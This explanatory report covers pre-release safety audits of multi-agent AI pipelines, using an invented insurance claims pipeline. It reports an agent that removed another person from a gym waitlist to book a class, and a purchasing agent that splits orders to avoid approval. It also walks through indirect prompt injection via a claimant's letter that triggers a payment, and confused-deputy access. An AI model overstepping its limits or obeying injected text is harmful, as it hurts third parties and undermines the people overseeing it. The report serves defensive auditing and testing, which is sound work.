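# Safety audits before release for multi-agent pipelines and agents offered as a service

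## What agent pipelines and rented agents are, and what an audit is

A safety audit before release is a documented check of a system against requirements set in advance, done before the system deals with real customers, money or data. AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and acts on other software. Companies have begun to chain several agents into one workflow, called a pipeline, and to rent agents from other firms instead of building their own. Whoever deploys such a system has to judge whether the whole system is safe to release, and agents that each pass their own checks can still fail when combined.

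### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop: the model produces a plan, the software turns the next step into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next round. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from prompts and fixed workflows. The loop lets an agent try a second approach when its first one fails, but it also means that nobody can write down the exact sequence of actions before the run.

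The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, enforces permissions and passes messages. Reid and colleagues distinguish it from the scaffold, the software that adds tools and memory, but an auditor has to examine both, so "harness" can cover both. Tools are the functions through which the model acts, such as a database query or a bank transfer. Memory is stored information from earlier interactions or outside sources. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds four more parts: the written instructions that define the agent's role, the protocols through which it communicates with tools and other agents, the controls on it (access limits, automatic guardrails and human approvals), and the logs of what it did.

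IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often confuse. Action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how freely it can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. An agent that can only read a claims database cannot corrupt it, however freely it plans, while an agent that can send money can do harm even under a strict procedure if it receives the wrong amount.

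### How agents combine

Two agents form a system as soon as one can affect what the other does or the information it has. Reid and colleagues count any channel, whether it is a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain language, or a file that both can edit. An auditor who maps only messages will therefore miss the connection between two agents that write to the same folder but never message each other.

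IMDA describes three simple patterns. In a sequential system, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. In a supervisor system, one agent, often called the orchestrator, coordinates several specialists and calls on them as if they were tools. In a swarm, the agents work at the same time and hand off to one another as needed. A task with known steps suits the sequential pattern, and an open-ended inquiry may suit a swarm. Many real systems mix the patterns. PwC Singapore, for example, drafts sections of internal reports with three agents in a mostly sequential workflow that can loop back to retrieve more material.

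The pattern determines how much there is to check. Four agents in a row have three handoffs, the points where one agent passes data or a request to another. Four agents in a swarm, where each can pass work to any other, have twelve possible routes, and a single task may use them in any order. IMDA points out that splitting the work also has a safety benefit, because each agent can have its own narrow set of tools and permissions, while a single agent doing everything would need them all.

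Sources differ on how common such systems are. IMDA calls it common for several agents to work together. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Part of the difference probably comes from how such systems are counted, because Reid and colleagues do describe coding tools whose main agent starts worker agents in parallel, and customer-facing systems built in stages, where a router agent passes a query to a specialist. In the staged systems, often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives all of the original context. An auditor outside software development is most likely to meet these simple staged pipelines.

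### An insurer's claims pipeline

This report uses an invented example of this kind throughout. An insurer wants to handle 10,000 claims a month with four agents in sequence. It built three of them and rents the triage agent from an outside provider.

| Agent | Who supplies it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | The insurer | Reads the claim form and attached documents and turns them into a structured record |
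| Triage | An outside provider | Sorts the claim by type and urgency and passes it on |
| Assessment | The insurer | Compares the claim with the policy and proposes an amount |
| Payment | The insurer | Pays the approved amount |

The handoff from triage to assessment can be a paragraph of prose or a form with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues use this handoff to illustrate a form, with fields for the claim number, policy number, date of the incident, amount claimed, and a list of supporting documents. If every claim goes through all the stages, the pipeline makes 30,000 handoffs a month, 20,000 of them between the insurer and the provider. An error that affects one claim in a thousand would affect ten claims a month.

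The set-up is not far-fetched. Allianz already uses a system of agents, Nemo, to assess and resolve simple claims within fixed procedures.

### Renting an agent, and the parties behind it

Agent-as-a-service means a provider hosts an agent and customers use it without controlling its model, prompts or code. *Agentic Metaverse Services* (2026) groups it with other software sold as a service, but the customer buys a smaller unit, a capability scoped to one task or role. Other agents can call that capability, and providers can combine it with others into larger services. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent counts as a service only when it comes with a service contract, a harness and governance metadata that make its actions traceable and revocable. That paper is a manifesto, so products on the market may not meet its definition.

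Among agents offered as a service, Reid and colleagues list Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock Agents, OpenAI Presence and bespoke customer-service agents. Suppliers of the bespoke agents often have their engineers work inside the customer's organisation. The customer's control varies widely across these arrangements, so an auditor learns little from knowing only that an agent is offered as a service.

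Behind a rented agent there is usually more than one company. IMDA draws the chain with these parties:

- the model developer, which trains the language model;
- the platform provider, which supplies the environment for building and running agents;
- the system provider or app developer, which assembles an agent for a particular use;
- the tooling provider, which supplies tools and connections to other software;
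- the deployer, which puts the system to use;
- the end user.

IMDA shows the chain as a diagram without defining each role, so the definitions here are the ordinary meanings of the terms. One company can hold several roles. The insurer is both system provider and deployer for the intake, assessment and payment agents. It is only the deployer for the triage agent, and the firm it rents that agent from may depend on another firm's platform and a third firm's model. The insurer would then rely on three companies but have a contract with only one. It would remain just as accountable, because IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain answerable for what the agents do.

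### Who governs the agents: three tiers

A contract gives less control over an agent than ownership does, so it matters who has authority over each agent. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rules it likes on them. Examples include an employee help desk and a coding agent on a private codebase. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment. Each governs its own agents, and all accept a common agreement, which the participants negotiate or a mediating party, such as a marketplace, sets. An example would be a buyer's procurement agent negotiating with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement, though Reid and colleagues note that the supplier's side is currently still usually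 a person. In open environments, there is no central authority. An agent meets counterparties whose owners and aims it cannot establish in advance, so distrust is the sensible default. Each successive tier adds risks to those of the previous one and leaves the deploying organisation with less control.

Rented agents are hard to place in this scheme. In a footnote, Reid and colleagues treat an agent that a vendor runs for a customer as one agent that the two deploy jointly, which leaves it under singular governance. They look at who has authority over the system, and the customer need not operate every control itself. By that rule, most rented agents belong to the singular tier because the customer sets the task, grants the permissions and can end the arrangement. But in the same report they place links between separately governed agents in the federated tier, where contract or platform terms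 are the only common rules. An agent whose provider alone chooses the model, writes the prompts and decides when to change them comes close to that description.

It is safer to treat the insurer's triage agent as under federated governance, because singular governance would assume that the insurer can inspect and adjust the agent, and it can do neither. The other three agents are under singular governance in their dealings with one another. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers changes tier, without any decision by its owner, once a customer uses an AI agent to communicate with it. They list claims processing among the tasks exposed to this, since a claimant's agent may have written the documents. A single pipeline of four agents can therefore involve all three tiers.

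### What makes a check an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. This is stricter than common usage, in which "audit" can mean almost any examination of an AI system. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures, but allows their use for other audits if the auditors have the right competence and keep the audit's objectives in mind.

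The parts of the definition apply well to a pipeline. The scope is the set of agents, handoffs and versions that the audit covers, and the period it covers. The criteria are the requirements, for instance that the payment agent pays only claims that the assessment agent has approved. Objective evidence is verifiable data relevant to the criteria, such as the payment agent's permission settings and the logs of trial runs. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with one criterion, recorded as conformity or nonconformity. The auditor reaches the conclusion by considering all the findings together. ISO's list ends there, but someone must still decide whether to release the system. That decision is usually made at a release gate, a point that the system passes only if it meets criteria set in advance.

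A test is one way to obtain evidence for an audit. For example, testers might run 500 old claims through the pipeline and measure the percentage that the triage agent sends to the right place. That result becomes a finding only once someone has set the required percentage. A red-team exercise is a test in which people or programs act as adversaries, for example by hiding instructions in a claimant's attached documents. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack proves much less because other attackers with more time might have succeeded.

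Monitoring happens after release. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, surveyed the practice through three workshops and a literature review and sorted it into six categories. One, functionality monitoring, checks whether a system continues to work as intended. Monitoring can catch a fault that the audit missed, but only once the system is handling real claims.

IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives the standard definition of certification as third-party attestation. This means that an outside body issues a statement, based on a decision, that something has met specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the standard's wording, cautions that the statement does not in itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate also covers only the requirements it was issued against. If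 the triage provider holds one for its information security management, the insurer learns something about how the provider runs its security but not whether the agent sorts claims correctly.

Audits themselves differ by who performs them, and ISO distinguishes three types:

- An organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself, or has someone do it on its behalf.
- A party with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, conducts a second-party audit, directly or through others.
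- An independent auditing body, such as a certifier, or a government authority conducts a third-party audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the companies that develop the most advanced models, uses "audit" more narrowly, only for third-party work that relies on deep access to non-public information. Under that definition, most of the checking done before an insurer releases a pipeline would not count as an audit.

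If the insurer pays a consultant to examine the insurer's own agents, the audit is still first-party, because the consultant works on the insurer's behalf. When the insurer examines the triage provider, the audit is second-party. An audit of the whole claims pipeline is therefore partly first-party and partly second-party, and the insurer can examine the rented agent only as deeply as the provider allows.

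## Why passing each agent separately does not clear the pipeline

Suppose the insurer tests the four agents in its claims pipeline separately, gives each one correct inputs, and finds that each handles 99% of claims correctly. If errors are independent and no later agent corrects an earlier one, the pipeline would handle only about 96% of claims correctly (0.99⁴), because all four agents must get a claim right. Roughly 390 of the 10,000 claims a month would be faulty, compared with 100 for any single agent. For the whole pipeline to reach 99%, each agent would have to be right about 99.75% of the time.

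Whether the agents fail independently matters less here than whether later agents correct earlier mistakes. The total would be 100 if the four agents always failed on the same claims, and 400 if they never did. A later agent could notice an earlier mistake, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents usually accept what they receive, where a human colleague might question an odd figure. In their invented example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The next agent orders materials for 105,000 units, another reschedules the factory, and a fourth books the trucks. Three of the four agents do their own jobs properly, so separate tests of those three would find nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite a study that measured correction in a three-role pipeline and found that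 later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Some failures happen without any agent making an error. In another of the 2025 examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. The same could happen in the claims pipeline if the assessment agent wrote "approved" to mean that the policy covers the accident, and the payment agent took it to mean the full amount was due.

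### Why a checking agent may not restore the loss

One remedy is to add an agent that checks the others. The assessment agent gets 100 claims in 10,000 wrong. The insurer could have a second, equally accurate agent assess every claim from scratch, and send any claim on which the two disagree to a person. A wrong amount would then get through only if both agents arrived at the same wrong figure. If their errors were independent, the second agent would be wrong on about one of those 100 claims, so at most about one wrong amount a month would get through.

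But two agents are likely to find the same claims hard. Suppose the second agent is also wrong on half of the 100, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. Then 30 bad claims get through. The half is illustrative, but the 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 350 models.

Kim and colleagues took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

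| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% therefore describes the smaller set, although Reid and colleagues (2026) apply it to the whole study. Both figures are well above chance. Some of the agreement may come from the tests themselves. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which compared 37 models on a similar test, found cases where the models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed.

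Multiple-choice results do not carry over directly to claims. An amount of money can be wrong in many ways, so two mistaken agents might give the same wrong amount less than 60% of the time. But a checker that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" can be wrong in only one way, so every claim that both agents get wrong gets through. In the example above, that would be 50 claims instead of 30.

Buying the checker from another company helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, make more similar errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the trend gives little reason to expect stronger models to make more varied errors. The insurer also may not know which model the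 rented triage agent runs on.

This kind of shared weakness is called model monoculture. Reid and colleagues (2025) give the example of five fraud-detection agents that all run on variants of one model. When fraudsters find wording that the model misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement leads the system to report high confidence. A checker can also go wrong by deferring to an answer it has seen, so it should assess the claim before seeing the first agent's answer.

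### Permissions that combine

Agents can also do together what none of them could do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proved this for cases where a capability needs several others at once. Say the intake agent can read medical reports but cannot send anything outside the company, while the triage agent can send messages outside but cannot open medical reports. Each agent alone satisfies a rule against sending medical data out, but the pair can break it once intake can pass text to triage.

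To find such combinations with Spera's method, the auditor lists every capability that the agents hold between them, adds any capability whose prerequisites are all on the list, and repeats until nothing changes. The combination is unsafe if a forbidden capability appears on the list. A computer can do this quickly, but the result is only as reliable as the capabilities and rules the auditor supplies. Spera works for a vendor, has a provisional patent on the method, and concedes that security researchers have known about the underlying effect for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% involved a step that needed several capabilities at once, so the precondition is common, but this figure does not measure how often harm follows.

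The confused deputy is an older, related problem. An agent or person without a permission asks an agent that has it to do something, and the second agent does it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the assistant does, and it runs the query with its own access.

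In the claims pipeline, a claimant could attach a letter saying that an assessor has already approved $4,000 and that payment must go out today. The intake agent copies this into the notes on the claim, and the payment agent reads the notes and pays. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, because only the payment agent made a payment, and it is allowed to. Reid and colleagues (2026) consider language models especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

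An auditor who reads the four permission lists one by one will therefore find nothing wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing two maps of the system, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where each piece of information came from. The payment in the example looks fine on the first map, but the second shows that the supposed approval came from the claimant's own letter.

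### Why authority should narrow at each delegation

*DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes the underlying problem less to prompt injection than to delegation in which a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. The remedy is for each agent to pass on only those of its own permissions that the next task requires. If every agent does this, no chain can end with more authority than the person at the start granted.

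Suppose a claims manager lets the pipeline pay claims of up to $5,000. If the payment agent has standing permission to make these payments, an attacker could use one successful injection to send $5,000 to any account, and do so again on the next claim. The insurer could instead issue a separate permission for each claim, such as permission to pay up to $1,050 to the policyholder's registered account within the next hour. An attacker who took over the payment agent could then do little more than get a genuine claim paid early.

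This works only if the system checks the permission every time the agent uses it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls for the authority at every step to be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a person. Reid and colleagues (2026) add that software should repeat the check at each privileged action, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since the task began.

Narrow authority limits the damage from a bad decision but doesn't make the decision right. If the assessment agent sets the amount too high, the permission will be too generous as well. Limits on single actions can also fail when an agent takes several actions together. In an example from Reid and colleagues (2025), a purchasing agent needs approval for orders above $10,000, so it splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

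### What clean test runs can establish

Testing the assembled pipeline would catch many of these failures, but passing every test only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. After n independent runs without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

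| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Faulty claims a month at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot show that it is. For this insurer, 30,000 runs amount to three months of claims. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester makes ten versions of each of 30 old claims, the 300 runs may provide little more evidence than 30 would, and 30 clean runs do not rule out a failure rate of 10%. Running one claim many times shows only how much the agents vary on that claim.

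The runs must also resemble real use. Old claims can't include new kinds of fraud that appear next year, and they may include few claims from a major storm. For tests in simulated conditions, Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. If the tests found no failures, the result would be zero, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. A factor of three would raise a bound of 1% to 3%, or 300 claims a month.

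This assumption fails against attackers, because they choose their inputs. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) discuss defining an agent as safe if it rarely meets an input that makes it fail, a definition they consider useless against a malicious actor. A fraudster who finds the one claim in 10,000 that fools the pipeline can submit it every day. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions over more repetitions under normal conditions.

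Counting clean runs also assumes that the tester recognises failures and that the system stays the same. An automated judge may miss the same errors as the agents. Reid and colleagues treat an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as, in effect, a different agent, so either change would send the count back to zero. If the provider updates the triage agent without telling the insurer, the insurer will not know that the earlier clean runs no longer count.

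### When clearing part by part does work

An engineer could fairly object that much of this applies to free-ranging agents, not to a narrow pipeline whose agents exchange fixed forms. Reid and colleagues (2026) partly agree. They see minimal scope for miscommunication and other interaction failures in tightly scoped systems that pass on the full context.

The statistics also support the objection. If faults arise only inside agents, and each agent's test inputs match what it will receive in use, 300 clean runs of each of the four agents give the same 1% bound as 300 clean runs of the whole pipeline, because all 1,200 separate runs had to succeed.

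A formal result also supports it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent a contract, a rule about its own behaviour. The paper proves that if the contracts together imply a safety property of the whole system, and every agent acts within what they allow at every step, the system keeps that property. The proof covers agents that learn by trial and error, with a mechanism that restricts them to permitted actions. A language model by itself is not guaranteed to stay within its contract, so ordinary software around it has to enforce the contract.

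For the insurer, one suitable property would be that no payment exceeds the amount on a valid assessment record or goes to an unregistered account. The payment software can check the claim number, amount and account against that record and refuse any payment that does not match. Only the assessment stage may create or change such a record. An auditor can then confirm that the property holds, whatever the models produce, by inspecting the two components and their permissions, as long as there is no other route to the bank and nobody changes the components.

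The same inspection cannot show that the amount is correct. A form's amount field accepts both $1,050 and $10,500, and a field for supporting documents can still contain hidden instructions from the claimant. The objection therefore holds for limits that software can enforce, but not for judgements that depend on how the models interpret a claim.

### Signing off on actions that nobody can list

Clearing a component also requires knowing what it can do. Reid and colleagues (2026) observe that in conventional risk management, assessors are expected to review each activity before it starts. An agent with a broad remit has no complete list of activities to review, and many such agents never leave the experimental stage because assessors will not authorise them.

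Franco and Gershenson proved that part of this difficulty is mathematical. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous requires predicting whether the harmless program will ever finish. No general method can do that for every program, so none can determine for every agent whether it is safe.

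Because real agents have time limits and finite memory, the question can be answered in principle, but the work required is enormous. If an agent's memory holds ten entries and each can take ten values, a checker that can only observe the agent's responses may need to examine more than ten billion situations. Reading the agent's code or model does not remove the problem in the worst case.

These results concern the hardest cases, and they do not make a simple claims agent impossible to assess. If the payment agent can only pay approved claims, its possible actions are easy to describe. But a list of approved tools no longer shows what an agent can do once it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code the agent writes. An assessment agent given an interpreter to calculate depreciation could use it for anything the surrounding system allows. The insurer could instead supply a depreciation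 calculator, or run the code where it cannot reach the network or the claims database.

The usual way to get an agent approved is to restrict it like this until an ordinary risk assessment can cover it, which makes it less useful. For agents with broader duties, Reid and colleagues (2026) suggest that the agent could submit each plan for approval before acting, or that the organisation could treat it like an apprentice and extend its duties as evidence builds up. They note that the comparison with an apprentice is limited because nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does.

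## What governments and standards bodies ask for before release

Most official guidance on testing agents before release is voluntary. It is good evidence of what experts consider worth checking, but it does not prove that pipelines passing the checks fail less often.

### Singapore's tests for agents

One of the fullest lists of tests comes from Singapore. IMDA revised its framework for agents in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It keeps the usual methods of software testing, which check components separately and then in combination, and adds four things to test because agents take actions as well as produce text:

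- **Task execution:** whether the agent completes the task accurately. For the insurer, the right amount has to reach the right claimant.
- **Policy compliance:** whether the agent follows the procedures and asks a person for approval when it should. If claims above $5,000 need a manager's approval, testers could submit one for $5,200 and see whether the pipeline stops.
- **Tool calling:** whether the agent calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order. A correct payment would still fail this test if the payment agent sent it before the assessment agent had approved it.
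- **Robustness:** how the agent responds to errors and unusual cases, such as a policy database that stops responding or a claim form with blank pages.

IMDA wants testers to examine the whole workflow, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls, as well as the final output, because a pipeline can do well on the first test and badly on the other three.

It also asks for the agents to be tested individually and together. The joint tests should look for behaviour that appears only when agents interact, such as competition, and for how the other agents are affected when an attacker has taken over one. For the claims pipeline, testers could make the triage agent mark every claim as urgent and see whether the assessment agent becomes less careful. An attacker could control any one of the four agents, or any of six possible pairs. IMDA does not specify which combinations to test, so the insurer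 has to choose and should record its reasons.

The test environment should resemble the real one as closely as possible, with tools and outside connections that behave as they will in use. But the more realistic the test, the more harm a faulty agent can do during it, and IMDA leaves organisations to balance realism against this risk. The insurer could connect the payment agent to a copy of the bank's system that moves no money but rejects and delays payments as the real one does.

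Because agents' behavior varies from run to run, IMDA recommends testing at scale on varied data, and repeating tests with both identical and slightly changed inputs. IMDA doesn't specify how many runs are needed, so the insurer has to work that out from the failure rate it will accept.

Long runs are hard to score. IMDA suggests exact, rule-based tests for structured tool calls, and a language model or a person for free-form reasoning. Someone still has to evaluate each run as a whole, because a pattern across several steps may not show in any single step. Current products use language models as judges, with people reviewing some of their work. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes as one another, so the reviewers should check a sample of the runs the judge passed as well as those it failed.

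IMDA treats all this testing as a baseline. Some failures between agents may appear only over time, so it recommends releasing agents gradually, for instance starting with experienced users or lower-risk systems.

### What the two Starter Kits add

IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026) covers applications that generate text, such as question-answering and summarisation systems. It deals with five risks: inaccurate output, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and attacks through prompts.

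Two of its tests for bias suit the insurer well. Parity testing compares outcomes statistically across groups of people. Perturbation testing changes one attribute and keeps everything else the same, so the insurer could submit a claim twice under different names and compare the amounts. The kit also includes tests for excessive caution, since an intake agent that refused to open medical reports would leak nothing from them but would be useless.

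Testers first treat the application as a black box and check its outputs. They then examine components, such as the input filters or the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), particularly when the outputs are unsatisfactory.

IMDA tells organisations to set their pass marks before testing but does not set any itself, because a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. A statement that a system "passed the Starter Kit tests" therefore means little without the pass marks. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some risks but none for bias or data leaks, because these depend too much on the organisation's own decisions and data. The insurer would have to write its own tests for bias and data leaks, and those tests may matter most to its customers.

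In January, Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) reported that IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents. The guidelines appeared on 14 October 2026 as the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

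The new kit puts much more weight on how an agent reached its result. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it respected its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. In one incident that IMDA's chief executive cited at the launch, an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have recorded a success.

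Singapore is also trying to turn some of its methods into an international standard. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. The standard could make results from different testers easier to compare, but it covers generative AI in general, not pipelines of agents.

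### Checking the handoffs and the overall task

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues define evaluation as establishing whether the system and its agents are fit for purpose, at deployment and throughout their use. They warn of a "task verification gap", which arises when people or software check each agent's work but nobody checks the final result against what the user originally wanted.

Suppose a claimant reports a theft and water damage on the same form, and the intake agent records only the theft. The other three agents could then handle the theft correctly, and each would pass a check against the record it received. To discover that the water damage was left out, an auditor would have to compare the payment with the original form.

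Reid and colleagues recommend that agents use fixed forms to hand work to each other. Software can check these forms for completeness, and auditors can attach logs and tests to them. IMDA makes a similar recommendation. The evidence for using forms is indirect. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. This shows that miscoordination is common, but not how much of it forms would prevent. A form with room for only one incident could even cause the omission in the example above.

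They also suggest logging both a message and what each agent inferred from it. They classify this as a control for recovering from failures, but it would also be useful in trial runs, where it could show before release that an agent had misread a word such as "approved".

### What the cyber agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, CISA and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the Australian edition. It overlaps with Singapore's framework but focuses more on attackers.

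Before deployment, the agencies want organisations to work out who might attack the system and how, and to base their test scenarios on those threats. They recommend running the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm, and having people look for loopholes. For systems of several agents, they suggest multi-agent red teaming or chaos testing, in which testers deliberately disrupt parts of the system. They also want organisations to rehearse detecting and containing an agent that an attacker has taken over.

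The agencies are more specific than IMDA about which test conditions to vary. They say testers should change the tools, the models and the degree of autonomy, and run tests with and without other agents present. An agent that behaves well alone in a laboratory may behave differently in a busy pipeline.

They also ask organisations to check that outside components come from trusted sources and are up to date, and to allow only approved tools in approved versions. An appendix advises organisations to use only components they fully understand and whose risks they accept. Read strictly, this advice would rule out the insurer's triage agent, because the insurer cannot see the agent's prompts or code. A looser reading would let the insurer use the agent after studying its behaviour and accepting the remaining risk, but the appendix gives no measure of how much understanding is enough.

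The agencies recommend using redundant agents to validate each other's outputs. This safeguard looks weaker given the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured, which mean that two agents often agree on a wrong answer.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that many methods for evaluating agents' security are still evolving, can give different results after small changes in wording, and only partly reflect real use. They say these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible", so they advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, expand agents' access in stages, and favour actions that people can reverse. For the insurer, that could mean starting with small claims and having a person release each payment.

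### The OWASP list of risks

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for applications built on agents in December 2025. OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed. An auditor can turn each risk on the list into a question about the system. The table draws on definitions from TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and its questions apply them to the claims pipeline.

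| Risk | A question for the insurer |
| --- | --- |
| Goal hijack | Can text in a claimant's letter change what an agent is trying to do? |
| Tool misuse | Can an agent use a permitted tool in a harmful way? |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Can an agent borrow another's access? |
| Supply chain weaknesses | Could the triage provider or a tool supplier pass on a compromised component? |
| Unexpected code execution | Can any agent run code it has written, and where? |
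| Memory and context poisoning | Can one false claim affect how agents treat later ones? |
| Insecure communication between agents | Can someone forge a message from the assessment agent? |
| Cascading failures | How far does one wrong record travel before something stops it? |
| Exploitation of human trust | Would a persuasive explanation lead a manager to approve a bad payment? |
| Rogue agents | Would anyone notice an agent acting outside its purpose? |

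OWASP (2025) says that the risks on its list reflect the experience of early adopters, and it links several of them to known incidents. The insurer still cannot tell from the list how likely a risk is in its own pipeline.

The cyber agencies recommend OWASP's lists as a basis for working out possible attacks, so the two agree partly because the agencies draw on OWASP. Companies that sell agents and platforms also help write such guidance. Chee names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the firms that IMDA consulted on its new kit. These firms know the technology well, but they also have an interest in checks that their products can pass.

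### The unfinished US overlays

US federal agencies use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper proposing overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

NIST's multi-agent overlay could become a detailed checklist for pipelines, but it is still a plan. In early December 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered one outline for download, on predictive AI, and no draft for multi-agent systems. NIST had renamed the project in October, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but the planned overlays still cover the same kinds of system.

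Even a finished overlay would cover only part of the audit. NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they could help the insurer check who can alter a payment record. The insurer would still have to test separately whether the assessment agent interprets the policy correctly.

### What is binding

The EU AI Act makes testing mandatory only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to test such a system before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A company that builds an agent and puts it to use under its own name counts as a provider. The Act also requires a written agreement that component suppliers will give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply.

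These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. The Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, so it would include a pipeline that sets health premiums but probably not one that only pays motor claims.

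By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The proposals focus on the most advanced models, so even if one passed, the insurer would still have to check how its own agents work together.

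CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported in October that Singapore's government was considering further measures.

| Source | Checks before release | Main difference from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDA, agent framework | Task execution, procedures, tool calls and robustness, in repeated and realistic runs | Tests agents both alone and together, but sets no number of runs |
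| IMDA, kit for text applications | Five risks, through outputs and then components | Includes bias and excessive caution; each organisation sets its own pass marks |
| IMDA, kit for agents, as Chee describes it | Tools, data, decisions, permissions and safeguards | Focuses on how the agent reached its result |
| Reid and colleagues | Fitness of the whole system for its purpose | Emphasises handoffs and the user's overall task |
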